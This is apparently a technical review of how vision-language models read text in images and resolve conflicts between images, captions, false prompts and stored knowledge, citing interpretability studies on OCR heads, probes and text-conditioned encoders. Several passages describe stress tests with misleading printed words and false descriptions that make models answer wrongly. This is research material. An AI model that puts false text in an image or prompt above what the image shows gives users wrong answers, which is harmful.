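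The difference from CLIP is not surprising. CLIP's class token receives the word through attention heads, so removing those heads blocks it. A VLM's language model can read the word by attending directly to the image tokens that cover it.

### What the question changes

If the language model does part of the reading, the wording of the question should change how much a misleading word in the image affects the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on LLaVA-1.5. They used 1,570 pictures, each with a wrong answer printed on it, and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge. They varied the instruction that came with the question.

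| Instruction | Accuracy with the wrong word | Loss compared with no added word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 45.2% | 42.3 points |
| Focus on visual aspects, then answer | 57.0% | 31.6 points |
| Describe the image first | 69.3% | 24.1 points |
| Describe it in visual detail first | 72.2% | 21.2 points |
| Focus on visual aspects and describe them in detail first | 73.1% | 19.7 points |
| The same, then look for missed details | 74.0% | 18.2 points |

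Asking for visual detail more than halved the loss, and telling the model to ignore the printed word reduced it further. When the image comes before the text, as is usual for LLaVA, these instructions can only change which image tokens the model attends to and how it uses their information.

The second row is the clearest evidence that wording alone matters, because the model still answers immediately. In the later rows, it first writes a description, and the answer can draw on that text. Once the model has written "a cat sitting on a sofa", it may no longer need the picture to identify the animal. This would fit Osaka and colleagues' finding that a sufficiently complete description makes access to the image unnecessary. The later rows therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from looking at different patches.

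The question has a similar effect inside Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) give an example using a picture of a cartoon mouse with the subtitle "[steamboat sound]". When the prompt asked for a transcription, the two attention heads that contribute most to reading attended to the subtitle. They attended to the mouse when the prompt asked which animal was in the picture, and to the lifesaver when it asked for the lifesaver's colour.

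This is selection, and it suggests how a question can weaken a misleading word's effect without changing the word's image tokens, by making the heads that could retrieve the word retrieve something else. The evidence comes from only one picture and two heads. Selection should help less when the word is printed on the object itself, because some image tokens then contain both the word and the object.

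### Do reading heads differ from copying heads?

The heads in the cartoon example belong to the language model, not the vision encoder. Researchers call them OCR heads, after optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text. Researchers disagree about whether these heads are specialized for reading text in images. Language models already have retrieval heads, which find a passage in a long text and help copy it into the answer, and reading from an image might use the same ones.

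Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, conclude that OCR heads, the attention heads that read text in images, are distinct from retrieval heads found using ordinary text. They hid a number or sentence in a long text, turned the text into images, and asked the model for the hidden part. A head scored a hit when the image patch it attended to most contained part of the answer that the model was writing. Its OCR score was the share of the answer's tokens with a hit. They selected heads whose scores averaged above 0.1 and exceeded 0.1 in at least a tenth of 1,200 examples, then compared them with the retrieval heads.

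They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The index was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. They also masked the top 20 heads of each kind and tested the models on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which ask about ordinary text. The scores are F1, in per cent.

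| Model and test | No masking | OCR heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, HotpotQA | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

In InternVL2-8B, OCR heads and retrieval heads look separate, because OCR heads matter for reading documents and retrieval heads matter for HotpotQA. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, masking the retrieval heads also harmed document reading.

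Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached the opposite conclusion with smaller Qwen models. Their models had to transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and a head received credit when it attended to the character or symbol the model was writing. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 OCR heads and the top 20 retrieval heads shared 13 heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, they shared 15, 15 and 13. Two random sets of 20 would share about one.

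Masking Qwen2-VL-2B's top 20 retrieval heads raised its error in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conversely, masking its top 20 OCR heads for text lowered its recall in the text-only retrieval test from 0.91 to 0.36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, masking 20 OCR heads did not affect retrieval. Masking 27 lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.41 when the heads were chosen on tables and to 0.34 when they were chosen on formulas, but only to 0.97 when they were chosen on text.

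Part of the disagreement comes from the Jaccard index, which has a lower maximum when two sets differ in size. Baek and colleagues found 91 per cent more OCR heads than retrieval heads on average. If a model has 100 retrieval heads and 191 OCR heads, the index cannot exceed 100/191, or 0.52, even if every retrieval head is also an OCR head. With those sizes, an index of 0.347 means that about 75 of the 100 retrieval heads are also OCR heads, which is close to the 65 to 85 per cent that Huangfu and colleagues found in their top 20. The exact sizes differ between models, but "clearly distinct" is a poor description of the two sets of heads in Qwen2-VL-7B.

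For InternVL2-8B, the same calculation gives only about 34 shared heads out of 100, and the masking results also point to separate groups. Huangfu and colleagues did not test any InternVL models. The Qwen models probably read with many of the heads they use for copying text, while InternVL2-8B relies more on separate ones. Training a Qwen model further on transcription does not seem to create new reading heads, since 17 to 20 of the top 20 stayed the same.

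Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads carry. They made pairs of images that differed in a single character. Keeping the attention weights from one image, they replaced its value vectors at the patches with that character with those from the other image. In text, this moved the difference between the two characters' logits by 4.5 towards the other character, compared with 0.7 for random heads in the same layers. Replacing value vectors elsewhere in the image moved it by 0.004. The shift was never large enough to change the character the model wrote, so these heads carry part of the information and other components supply the rest.

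### Reading heads that also name objects

Feucht and colleagues found that OCR heads are not limited to text. They selected heads by their output rather than their attention, using the logit lens to measure how strongly each head's output at the last position favoured the word shown in the image. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of heads made four VLMs unable to read the words, while removing the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

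They then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to patches of a photograph that contained no text. The model wrote "feathers" when the heads attended to a bird's wing and "branch" when they attended to a branch. The model seems to use the same mechanism to put image content into words, whether the heads attend to a printed word or an object.

To apply this to any image token without rerunning the model, Feucht and colleagues combined the heads into one matrix:

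L = sum over the selected heads of W_O × W_V

W_V turns a token's vector into a value vector, and W_O turns that value vector into the head's contribution to the token that is attending. L therefore gives approximately what all the selected heads together would pass on if they attended fully to one token. Applying the logit lens to this output shows which words it makes most likely. This "verbalization lens" produced sensible words such as "cloud" from image tokens at the very start of the language model, where the ordinary logit lens mostly gives noise. It is better evidence of what a picture contains than of where things are, because it locates objects only slightly better than the ordinary lens, with an average overlap with the true outlines of 0.19 against 0.16 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

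To test whether the models use this information, the researchers also ran the matrix in reverse. From the word "ant", they computed the direction in an image token that the heads would turn into "ant", and they did the same for "iPod". When they removed the "ant" direction from the image tokens of an ant photograph and added the "iPod" direction, Qwen3-VL-2B described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem. On 256 ImageNet photographs, such edits swapped objects in the models' descriptions more effectively than edits that used the words' output vectors directly. The added direction had to be stronger than the one it replaced, about four times as strong in the ant example, so the model may not rely on it as much in ordinary use.

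This makes switching off reading heads riskier in the language model than in CLIP's encoder. In CLIP, removing them from the class token's input reduced reading ability but barely affected object recognition. In the language model, it could also make the model worse at naming objects. Huangfu and colleagues found that removing the heads shared by reading and retrieval harmed answers on POPE no more than removing random heads. But the model can answer POPE's yes-or-no questions without retrieving an object's name from the image. The loss should be greater for a question such as "What animal is this?", where the answer has to come from the image.

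## When text overrides what the image shows

A misleading sentence in the prompt, unlike a misleading word printed on the picture, can cause a wrong answer while the image tokens stay correct. For example, a model shown a blue square and asked "The square is red. What colour is the square?" might answer "red" even though the image tokens still encode blue.

When a false sentence leads a model to call a blue square red, this is override if the image tokens still encode blue, and recoding if the answer changed because the sentence changed those tokens. In a causal model, recoding is possible only if the sentence comes before the image. When it does, a researcher can run the same image after neutral text of the same length, then copy the image tokens at every layer from that run into the run with the false sentence. If the model still answers "red", the sentence must be acting through other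 tokens. If it now answers "blue", the error depended on the change to the image tokens. The changed tokens may still have encoded blue and picked up the word "red" as well. A probe for the square's colour could help to settle this.

### Locating the error

Three questions help to locate the cause of a wrong answer, and each needs a different tool.

| Question | Tool | Evidence for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
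| Did the image tokens encode the correct content? | Linear probe on the image tokens | The probe reads blue, and cannot do so from the text alone |
| Did that content reach the answer position? | Logit lens at the last position, then activation patching there | "Blue" gains probability, and patching from a run with a green square moves the answer to "green" |
| Did something else outweigh it there? | Removing or scaling the heads that carry the false text | "Blue" comes back |

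Suppose the image raises the logit of "blue" by 4 at the answer position, and a false sentence in the prompt raises the logit of "red" by 6. The model answers "red", but it would answer "blue" if the sentence's contribution were removed. If the image had contributed nothing, the model would have to guess once the sentence's contribution was removed.

Some errors involve no false text, only a model that hardly uses the picture. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, measured this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with questions from GQA. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors of the relevant object's image tokens with the mean over all image tokens:

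Δ = log P(correct answer) − log P(correct answer after the replacement)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. For questions such as "Is the chain black or yellow?", Δ was small whether the model was right or wrong, a pattern called language-prior dominance. Two narrower interventions were attention knockout, which tests the direct link from the answer position to the object, and switching off the feed-forward step, which tests the processing within a single token. These results are averages over types of question, so they cannot show why the model gave a particular answer. A small Δ can also mean that neighbouring patches held the same information.

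### False descriptions and captions

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested how often models follow a description that contradicts the picture. They had GPT-4o write a true and a false description for each question, and they warned the models that the added text might be wrong. To measure the preference for text, they kept only the questions for which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone:

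text preference = answers that match the text / answers that match the text or the image

The table shows results with false descriptions on 1,000 questions from VQAv2.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, false description | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
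| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

These models all date from 2024, and they differ too much to support a general claim that VLMs trust text over images. The weakness can still matter in practice. When a web page's code named the wrong company, Molmo-7B's accuracy at identifying the brand from the code and a screenshot fell from 87.4 to 41.4 per cent.

In Phi-3.5, putting the text before the image increased the model's preference for text. Deng and colleagues suggest that the language model is biased towards what comes first. But false text before the image can also change how the model represents the image tokens, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

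Asking LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy when given false descriptions only from 28.7 to 34.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 71.3 per cent. So few examples are very unlikely to have improved the model's visual perception, and its accuracy without added text fell by two points. The training mostly changed how much weight the model gives the text. But it also lowered accuracy with true descriptions from 92.3 to 87.6 per cent.

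Models can also let the image override the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with wrong captions and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters each to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image, often naming the object in the picture instead.

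Qwen2.5-VL did well on both tasks with the ordinary photographs in Pascal VOC, but it named the pictured object in only 34.5 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Images this small may have provided only weak evidence of the object. This would fit another result from Deng and colleagues, that models tend to follow the text when their confidence is high for the text and low for the image.

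To see whether the models had lost the information, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, the probes recovered both the image label and the caption label after the early layers. In the last layers, another probe detected with almost perfect accuracy whether the two labels agreed. But Qwen2.5-VL answered most Pascal VOC questions correctly, so these results provide little evidence about its failures on CIFAR-10.

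They also grouped the vectors without using any labels. The better the groups matched the image labels compared with the caption labels, the more accurately the model tended to report the image, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and tasks. However, they measured this at the last layer, one step from the output, so it comes close to measuring the answer itself.

Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual attention heads at the prompt's last token by a constant. They found an "image head" that shifts the answer toward the image, a "caption head" that shifts it toward the caption, and a "router head" that shifts it toward whichever one the question asks about. They selected the heads using Pascal VOC, so CIFAR-10 is an independent test.

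| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CIFAR-10, report the image | Pascal VOC, report the image | Pascal VOC, report the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head × 10 | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head × 10 | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head × 10 | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

Strengthening the image head can restore some correct answers on CIFAR-10, so in those cases the model had encoded the image's content but the caption had outweighed it. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even at ten times the head's normal strength.

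### When the user's claim is false

A prompt can imply a false claim without stating it outright, as when a user asks a model to "describe the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of such prompts on three models, using pictures whose objects the model could count correctly when asked directly. The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they followed the false number in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases. One described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their own counts when there were more than four objects.

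The study then looked for heads whose removal restored the true number. It removed single heads by replacing their output with an average, which erases what each head contributes about the current input. Removing three heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, and ten in each of the other two models, had a large effect.

| Model | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
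|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Removing random heads from the same layers lowered agreement with the false number by only two to six points. The selected heads also mattered when the prompt named a false colour, so they aren't specific to numbers.

Many of these heads are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. The two models share half of their top ten heads. They have different vision components but the same language model, Qwen2, so the heads probably come from the language model.

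If the image came before the text, as is usual for these models, this is a clear case of override. If the text came first, removing first-layer heads might also have stopped the number from reaching the image tokens.

A false claim can also come from a document. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave four models chest X-rays paired with reports and asked whether each image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Some reports were wrong, such as a normal report paired with an abnormal X-ray. No model ever answered "contradicts". Qwen2-VL-7B answered "supports" in at least 99 per cent of cases, while LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly failed to follow the required format.

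One explanation is that the models detect the conflict but their answers don't show it. Eldagla and colleagues trained probes to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones and got AUCs between 0.638 and 0.654. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random mismatched pair higher than a random matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models register the conflict, but only as uncertainty.

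Even that may be too generous, because a probe could get this score without using the X-ray. There were 738 matching pairs and 738 mismatched ones, which consisted of 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports and 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports. If both sets use the same X-rays, which seems likely because the totals match, 65.2 per cent of the wrong reports are normal but only 34.8 per cent of the right ones are. A rule that calls every normal report a mismatch would then have an AUC of (0.652 + 0.652) / 2, or 0.652, which is almost exactly what the probes achieved. Eldagla and colleagues recommend a test with the text alone.

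The interventions in InternVL2-8B are evidence against the idea that the model internally reaches the answer "contradicts" but doesn't give it. Adding the average difference between mismatched and matching pairs to the model's vectors never produced that answer, at any of six strengths. The strongest addition only raised the rate of "inconclusive" answers from 8.5 to 16.9 per cent. With the "inconclusive" option removed, the model answered "contradicts" for at most 3.0 per cent of the mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3 per cent of the matching ones. But if the probe's signal only reflects the report's wording, adding more of it could not reveal a conflict. The simplest explanation is that these general-purpose models cannot read the X-rays well enough, so there was no correct content for the report to override.

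Eldagla and colleagues also swapped image tokens between the matched and mismatched runs. This changed the reading for a mismatch by at most about 0.015, at layer 20, which is weak evidence that the false reports did not work mainly by changing the image tokens.

Newer models may behave differently. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open models with blank images in place of pictures. In 28.1 per cent of cases, the blank image registered inside the model and affected its output, but the model still invented an answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, this rate rose from 25.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 40.1 per cent at 72 billion, but the behaviour almost disappeared in Qwen3-VL. Although the study tested blank images rather than false claims, the change between generations is a reason not to assume that results from 2024 models still hold.

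### Stored knowledge against the picture

A model's training can also lead it to a wrong answer. If it has learned that strawberries are red, it may call a blue one red. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 objects and asked models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" A model should answer the first question from the picture and the second from its stored knowledge.

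| Model | "This", recoloured | "Most", recoloured | "Most", normal colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 81.7% | 37.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.7% | 47.5% | 87.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 82.6% | 43.3% | 84.5% |

When the picture conflicted with a model's prior knowledge, the model usually followed the picture, even if the question was not about it. In a similar test with resized objects, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on "most" questions fell from 96.6 to 23.2 per cent. So a model that accepts a false sentence in the prompt may still follow the picture over its prior knowledge.

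The logit lens suggests that the two answers compete. For "most" questions about recoloured objects, LLaVA-NeXT's top-ranked answer changed at least once between layers in 58 per cent of cases, more often towards the picture's colour than away from it. For "this" questions, the top-ranked answer had usually settled on the picture's colour by the middle layers.

Larger models may resolve the conflict better. According to *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the colour in the picture had a higher final logit than the expected colour in 58 per cent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and 87 per cent for the 26-billion version. The study found that the models encode the visual information clearly even when their answers follow the expectation. Copying in vectors for the whole input sequence changed 60 to 84 per cent of the answers from what the picture showed to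 what was expected. The answers therefore depended on those vectors, but this result does not show which tokens or layers mattered.

### Correct information that goes unused

A model can ignore correct visual information even without false text or a strong expectation. Liu and colleagues compared LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers with what they could read directly from its image tokens. In one task, the model had to pick which of two paintings matched the style of a third. To get an answer from the image tokens, the researchers averaged the value vectors for each painting and chose the option whose average was more similar to that of the third. They tested visual similarity in the same way. For correspondence, they used the point matching task from their SPair-71K test.

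| Task | Model right | Vectors right | Vectors right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |
| Correspondence | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last column and conclude that the model fails to use information it has. But the first two tasks offer only two options, so random guessing would be right in half of the cases where the model was wrong. Guessing alone would give 23.1 per cent for art style and 10.4 per cent for visual similarity. It matters less for correspondence, where the method has to find a point anywhere in the picture.

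The difference between the first two columns is better evidence. In the art-style task, a simple comparison of vectors got 81.1 per cent right, while the model did little better than chance. The vector score may be somewhat too high if, as in the researchers' other tests, it comes from whichever head did best. More importantly, the researchers did the averaging and comparing themselves. The image tokens clearly encode something about style, but the model may never have learned to average the tokens from a whole painting and compare the result with another painting's.

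A model can read every fact correctly and still give the wrong answer. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards with costs, weights, colours and rules about which items go together, and asked them to choose a set that met all the conditions. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly on its own, but chose a valid set from eight cards in only 19.75 per cent of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-3B found a valid set in only 5.8 per cent of the 362 grids from which it had read every fact correctly.

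None of the three questions about override covers this failure, because the model may receive all the facts, with nothing outweighing them, and still fail. The failure is also only partly visual, since Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 33.5 per cent of cases when given the same facts as text.

### Does readable mean available?

When a probe or logit lens recovers the right answer from a model's internal activations, researchers often infer that the model "knew" it. Zhang (2026) tested this inference in *Encoded but Disconnected*, using POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Zhang collected wrong answers from three models and applied the logit lens to the last token in the middle layers. The correct answer ranked first in at least one of these layers for 74.5 per cent of the errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5 per cent in InternVL3-8B.

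But there are only two possible answers, so if the middle layers favour "yes" whatever the image shows, every mistaken "no" will look like hidden knowledge and no mistaken "yes" will. Zhang reports a similar pattern. The middle layers favoured the correct answer for 95 to 100 per cent of mistaken "no" answers and less than 5 per cent of mistaken "yes" answers. In LLaVA, mistaken "no" answers with a "yes" in the middle layers made up 74 per cent of all errors, nearly all of the 74.5 per cent. A useful control would be to test images for which the model correctly says "no". If the middle layers favour "yes" there too, they show a general bias towards "yes" rather than knowledge of the image.

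Zhang also used activation patching to test whether the middle-layer signal affects the answer. Zhang inserted vectors from runs in which the model had answered correctly into runs in which it had answered wrongly, and this almost never corrected the answer. Patching whole vectors corrected at most 1 in 50 wrong answers, and Zhang concludes that the signal is not causally active.

The design makes this result likely whether or not the signal matters. Zhang used only pairs with opposite correct answers, so if the model wrongly answers "no" in one run, the other run must be one where it correctly answered "no". The vectors from that other run carry "no", so copying them can only push the model towards the mistake it has already made. A better test would take cases where the model correctly answers "yes", remove the "yes" signal from the middle layers, and see whether the answer changes.

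One head in InternVL3-8B did seem to matter. Intervening on it corrected 26 per cent of the errors in one sample and 32 per cent in another. But replacing its output with random noise of the same size corrected 14 per cent, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, show another way to misread a failed intervention. They asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in, with four lettered options. They took the average difference in activations between two quarters, such as top left and bottom right, and added it at the word for the object. They measured how often the model's preferred letter switched to match, compared with a random change of the same size. The intervention worked in all ten models when the prompt asked for only a letter. When the prompt said "Let's think step by step", the effect was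 close to zero in eight.

In InternVL3-8B, the location still reached the answer. The logit of the matching letter rose by 0.421, just too little to make it the top choice. Wang and Xu also took this measurement at the first word after the prompt, when a model that reasons step by step is not yet choosing a letter. When they measured again in three models just before the model wrote its letter, the logit rose by 0.309 to 0.538. In three models that answered reasonably well when reasoning step by step, the same change lowered the accuracy of the final answer by 13 to 16 points. A null result therefore applies only to the place, moment and measure the researcher chose. Because these experiments changed a text token, they concern how information travels to the answer, not what the image tokens encode.

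Making the model use information without supplying it is stronger evidence that the information was available. Golovanevsky and colleagues did this for recoloured objects with a steering vector. They took the last token's vector after a "this" question, subtracted the one after a "most" question, and averaged the difference over all the objects. When they added this vector to the last token in a few middle to late layers, 90 to 94 per cent of the answers they tried to change switched from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. The same vector worked for objects with many different colours, so it cannot have contained each answer, and the model must have taken the colour from the picture.

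Removing the heads that carry a false number meets the same standard, since it gives the model no information about how many waterlilies there are. In both cases, the model already had the correct content and could use it to answer. Steering in the other direction, from the picture's colour to the usual one, worked in only 46 to 57 per cent of cases, so stored knowledge seems harder to recover once the picture has overridden it.

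## Should text be allowed to shape visual features?

When text overrides correct image tokens, improving those tokens cannot prevent the error. Other errors start in the vision encoder, which may drop a detail needed to answer the question. One remedy is to give the encoder the question as well as the image. The opposite approach is to keep the image's vectors independent of the prompt, so that text affects only how later tokens use them.

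Both policies concern typed text, not words written in the picture.

### The argument for letting text in

The case for letting text shape visual features has three premises:

1. The vectors that represent an image have limited room, because there is a fixed number of them and each has a fixed length.
2. Different tasks need different details. Reading a serial number needs fine strokes, while judging whether a street is busy needs the layout of the whole scene.
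3. The text tells the model which details the task needs.

If all three are true, an encoder that has the question can fit more of the needed details into the same vectors.

Question-first prompts are a poor test of this argument because, in most VLMs, the question reaches the language model but not the vision encoder. Their lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence about encoders that take text as input.

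Such encoders are older than today's VLMs. In 2017, Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, in a network that answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. A second network read the question and computed two numbers for each visual feature:

new feature = γ × old feature + β

If a feature responds to red, a question about red objects might set γ to 2 and double the feature's response, while a γ of 0 would erase it. β adds the same amount everywhere, even where nothing is red. InstructBLIP later put the instruction into the connector but left the encoder unchanged.

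*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) feeds the question into every layer of the image encoder. A separate text network turns the question into vectors, which join the image patches. The patches can attend to these vectors, but the vectors can't attend to the patches. Adding the question to the encoder raised the average score by 1.5 points with a 1-billion-parameter language model and by 1.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with models trained without this addition on the same data for the same number of steps.

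The largest gains were on documents, where small print makes room in the image tokens scarce, as the first premise predicts. But a simpler way to get more room is to cut a large image into tiles and use 256 image tokens for each, which these models can do. The table compares three setups of the 1-billion-parameter model: one tile with the question in the encoder, one tile without it, and the original model with up to 36 tiles.

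| Test | One tile | One tile, question in encoder | Up to 36 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 68.6 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 33.9 | 37.3 | 63.0 |
| TextVQA (words in photographs) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 82.1 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 56.0 | 55.9 | 61.0 |

Adding tiles helps far more than giving the encoder the question, though it can require 36 times as many image tokens. The first premise is therefore mostly a claim about efficiency. The encoder kept much of its advantage when it received a generic query instead of the real question, which suggests part of the gain came from the training. The two models scored about the same on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects.

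In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) report a much larger gain. Their encoder, LIVE, takes in the question along with the image and produces one vector, which the system compares with the vectors of possible answers. They trained it on ImageNet photographs paired with questions and answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, about 16.4 million combinations in all. For an apple labeled "iPod", LIVE attended to the label when the question was about the text and to the apple when it was about the fruit.

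On MMVP, a test with pairs of similar pictures that differ in one detail, LIVE scored 76.3 per cent, against 42.0 for the best earlier system it was compared with. These numbers may not measure the same thing. In each of the test's nine categories, the earlier encoders' scores are all multiples of 1/15, but two of LIVE's, 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, are multiples only of 1/30. The earlier scores are probably the percentage of pairs with both pictures right, and LIVE's the percentage of single pictures. If errors within a pair were independent, 76.3 per cent of pictures would correspond to about 58 per cent of pairs, which would still be a gain, but of 16 points instead of 34.

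Mao and colleagues also replaced the specific questions with "Caption the image." In a smaller version of LIVE, this lowered the MMVP score only from 69.5 to 65.1 per cent, but accuracy on GQA's questions about everyday scenes fell from 67.4 to 13.1 per cent. The GQA drop was almost inevitable, since LIVE has to produce a vector that matches the answer, which it cannot do without the question. The drop confirms that LIVE uses the question, but it doesn't show that the question helps LIVE extract more from the image.

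### SteerViT: text inside a frozen encoder

A fairer test would compare adding text inside the encoder with adding it just after. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Steerable Visual Representations* using SteerViT, which adds text to an existing encoder without changing its weights. SteerViT produces image vectors rather than written answers, so its results concern only the features.

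Their main version uses DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. A frozen text network, RoBERTa, turns a phrase such as "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples" into vectors, and a small trained network converts these to the width of the image vectors. Ruthardt and colleagues then insert a cross-attention layer into every second block of the encoder, six in all. In Flamingo, text tokens attend to the image through such layers. Here the image patches supply the queries and the phrase supplies the keys and values, so the patches take in the text:

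new patch vectors = old patch vectors + tanh(α) × cross-attention(patches, phrase)

α is a learned number for each inserted layer. It starts at 0, and because tanh(0) is 0, the network is identical to DINOv2 when training begins. If α grows to 0.5, the layer adds 46 per cent of the cross-attention output. After training, a user can scale every α down. Scaling it by 0.6 in this example would lower the share to 29 per cent.

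The new parts have 21 million parameters. They learn from 2.28 million pairs of images and phrases by predicting which patches show the object the phrase describes.

To measure the effect, Ruthardt and colleagues used an image generator to add one of five objects, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen, to photographs of six kinds of scene. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, the encoder had to find another among 495 pictures of kitchens. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time because it mostly matched kitchens that looked alike. SteerViT, which was also given a phrase describing the object, succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time.

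The next table adds two more tests. The classification test measures how accurately linear probes tell apart similar kinds of dogs, birds and cars when the phrase is only a general word such as "dog". The other test is recognising one particular object, such as telling one person's mug from other mugs. Its phrase is a detailed description, and its score summarises precision and recall.

| Encoder | Classification | Finding the added object | Recognising one particular object |
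|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no text | 89.0 | 43.7 | 29.6 |
| Text added after the last layer | 91.8 | 93.3 | 36.6 |
| SteerViT | 87.7 | 96.0 | 58.1 |
| SteerViT without the tanh factor | 83.5 | 94.6 | 47.1 |

SteerViT loses 1.3 points on ordinary classification. Its phrases can also be too vague to help. When the phrase was only "mug" or "shoe", its score for recognising a particular object fell to 27.9, below DINOv2's 29.6. Scaling α by 0.6 removed the average loss on classification and on outlining objects, while the features still responded strongly to the phrase.

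The second row does not fit the argument well. A model that uses text only after the encoder has finished finds the added object almost as well as one that uses text inside the encoder, and it classifies better. DINOv2's vectors must therefore already contain information about the fruit bowl, and the text only has to help extract it. For recognising a particular mug, however, text inside the encoder works much better, even though both versions had the same detailed descriptions.

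The answer also depends on the encoder. With SigLIP, the type of encoder that Gemma 3 uses, the score for finding the added object was 75.4 per cent when text entered after the last layer and 91.3 per cent when it entered inside the encoder. With MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches, the scores were 41.0 and 74.9 per cent. The argument for letting text shape visual features is therefore best supported for fine details and for encoders whose final vectors leave out a lot.

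### The argument for keeping text out

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A record of what an image shows should not depend on who asks or how they phrase the question.
2. Text can be false or hostile, and any feature that text can change is one that an attacker can change.
3. Developers can check features once and reuse them if no later text can alter them.

The conclusion is that text should act only after the image's vectors are fixed.

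SteerViT is an example of the problem described in the first premise. Ruthardt and colleagues gave it photographs of people, animals and objects, along with a one-word text prompt. When the prompt was "animal", the people were far from the animals in a map of the image vectors. When it was "eye", the people were next to the animals. This dependence on the prompt is useful for a search engine, but a hospital that compares two scans of the same patient would not want the difference to depend on what each doctor typed.

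Visual features computed without a text prompt are biased too. DINOv2 favours the most prominent object in a picture, and SigLIP learned from captions, which describe what people find worth mentioning. But these biases are the same for every user, so developers can measure them once and allow for them, whereas a bias that varies with the prompt has to be measured again for each kind of prompt.

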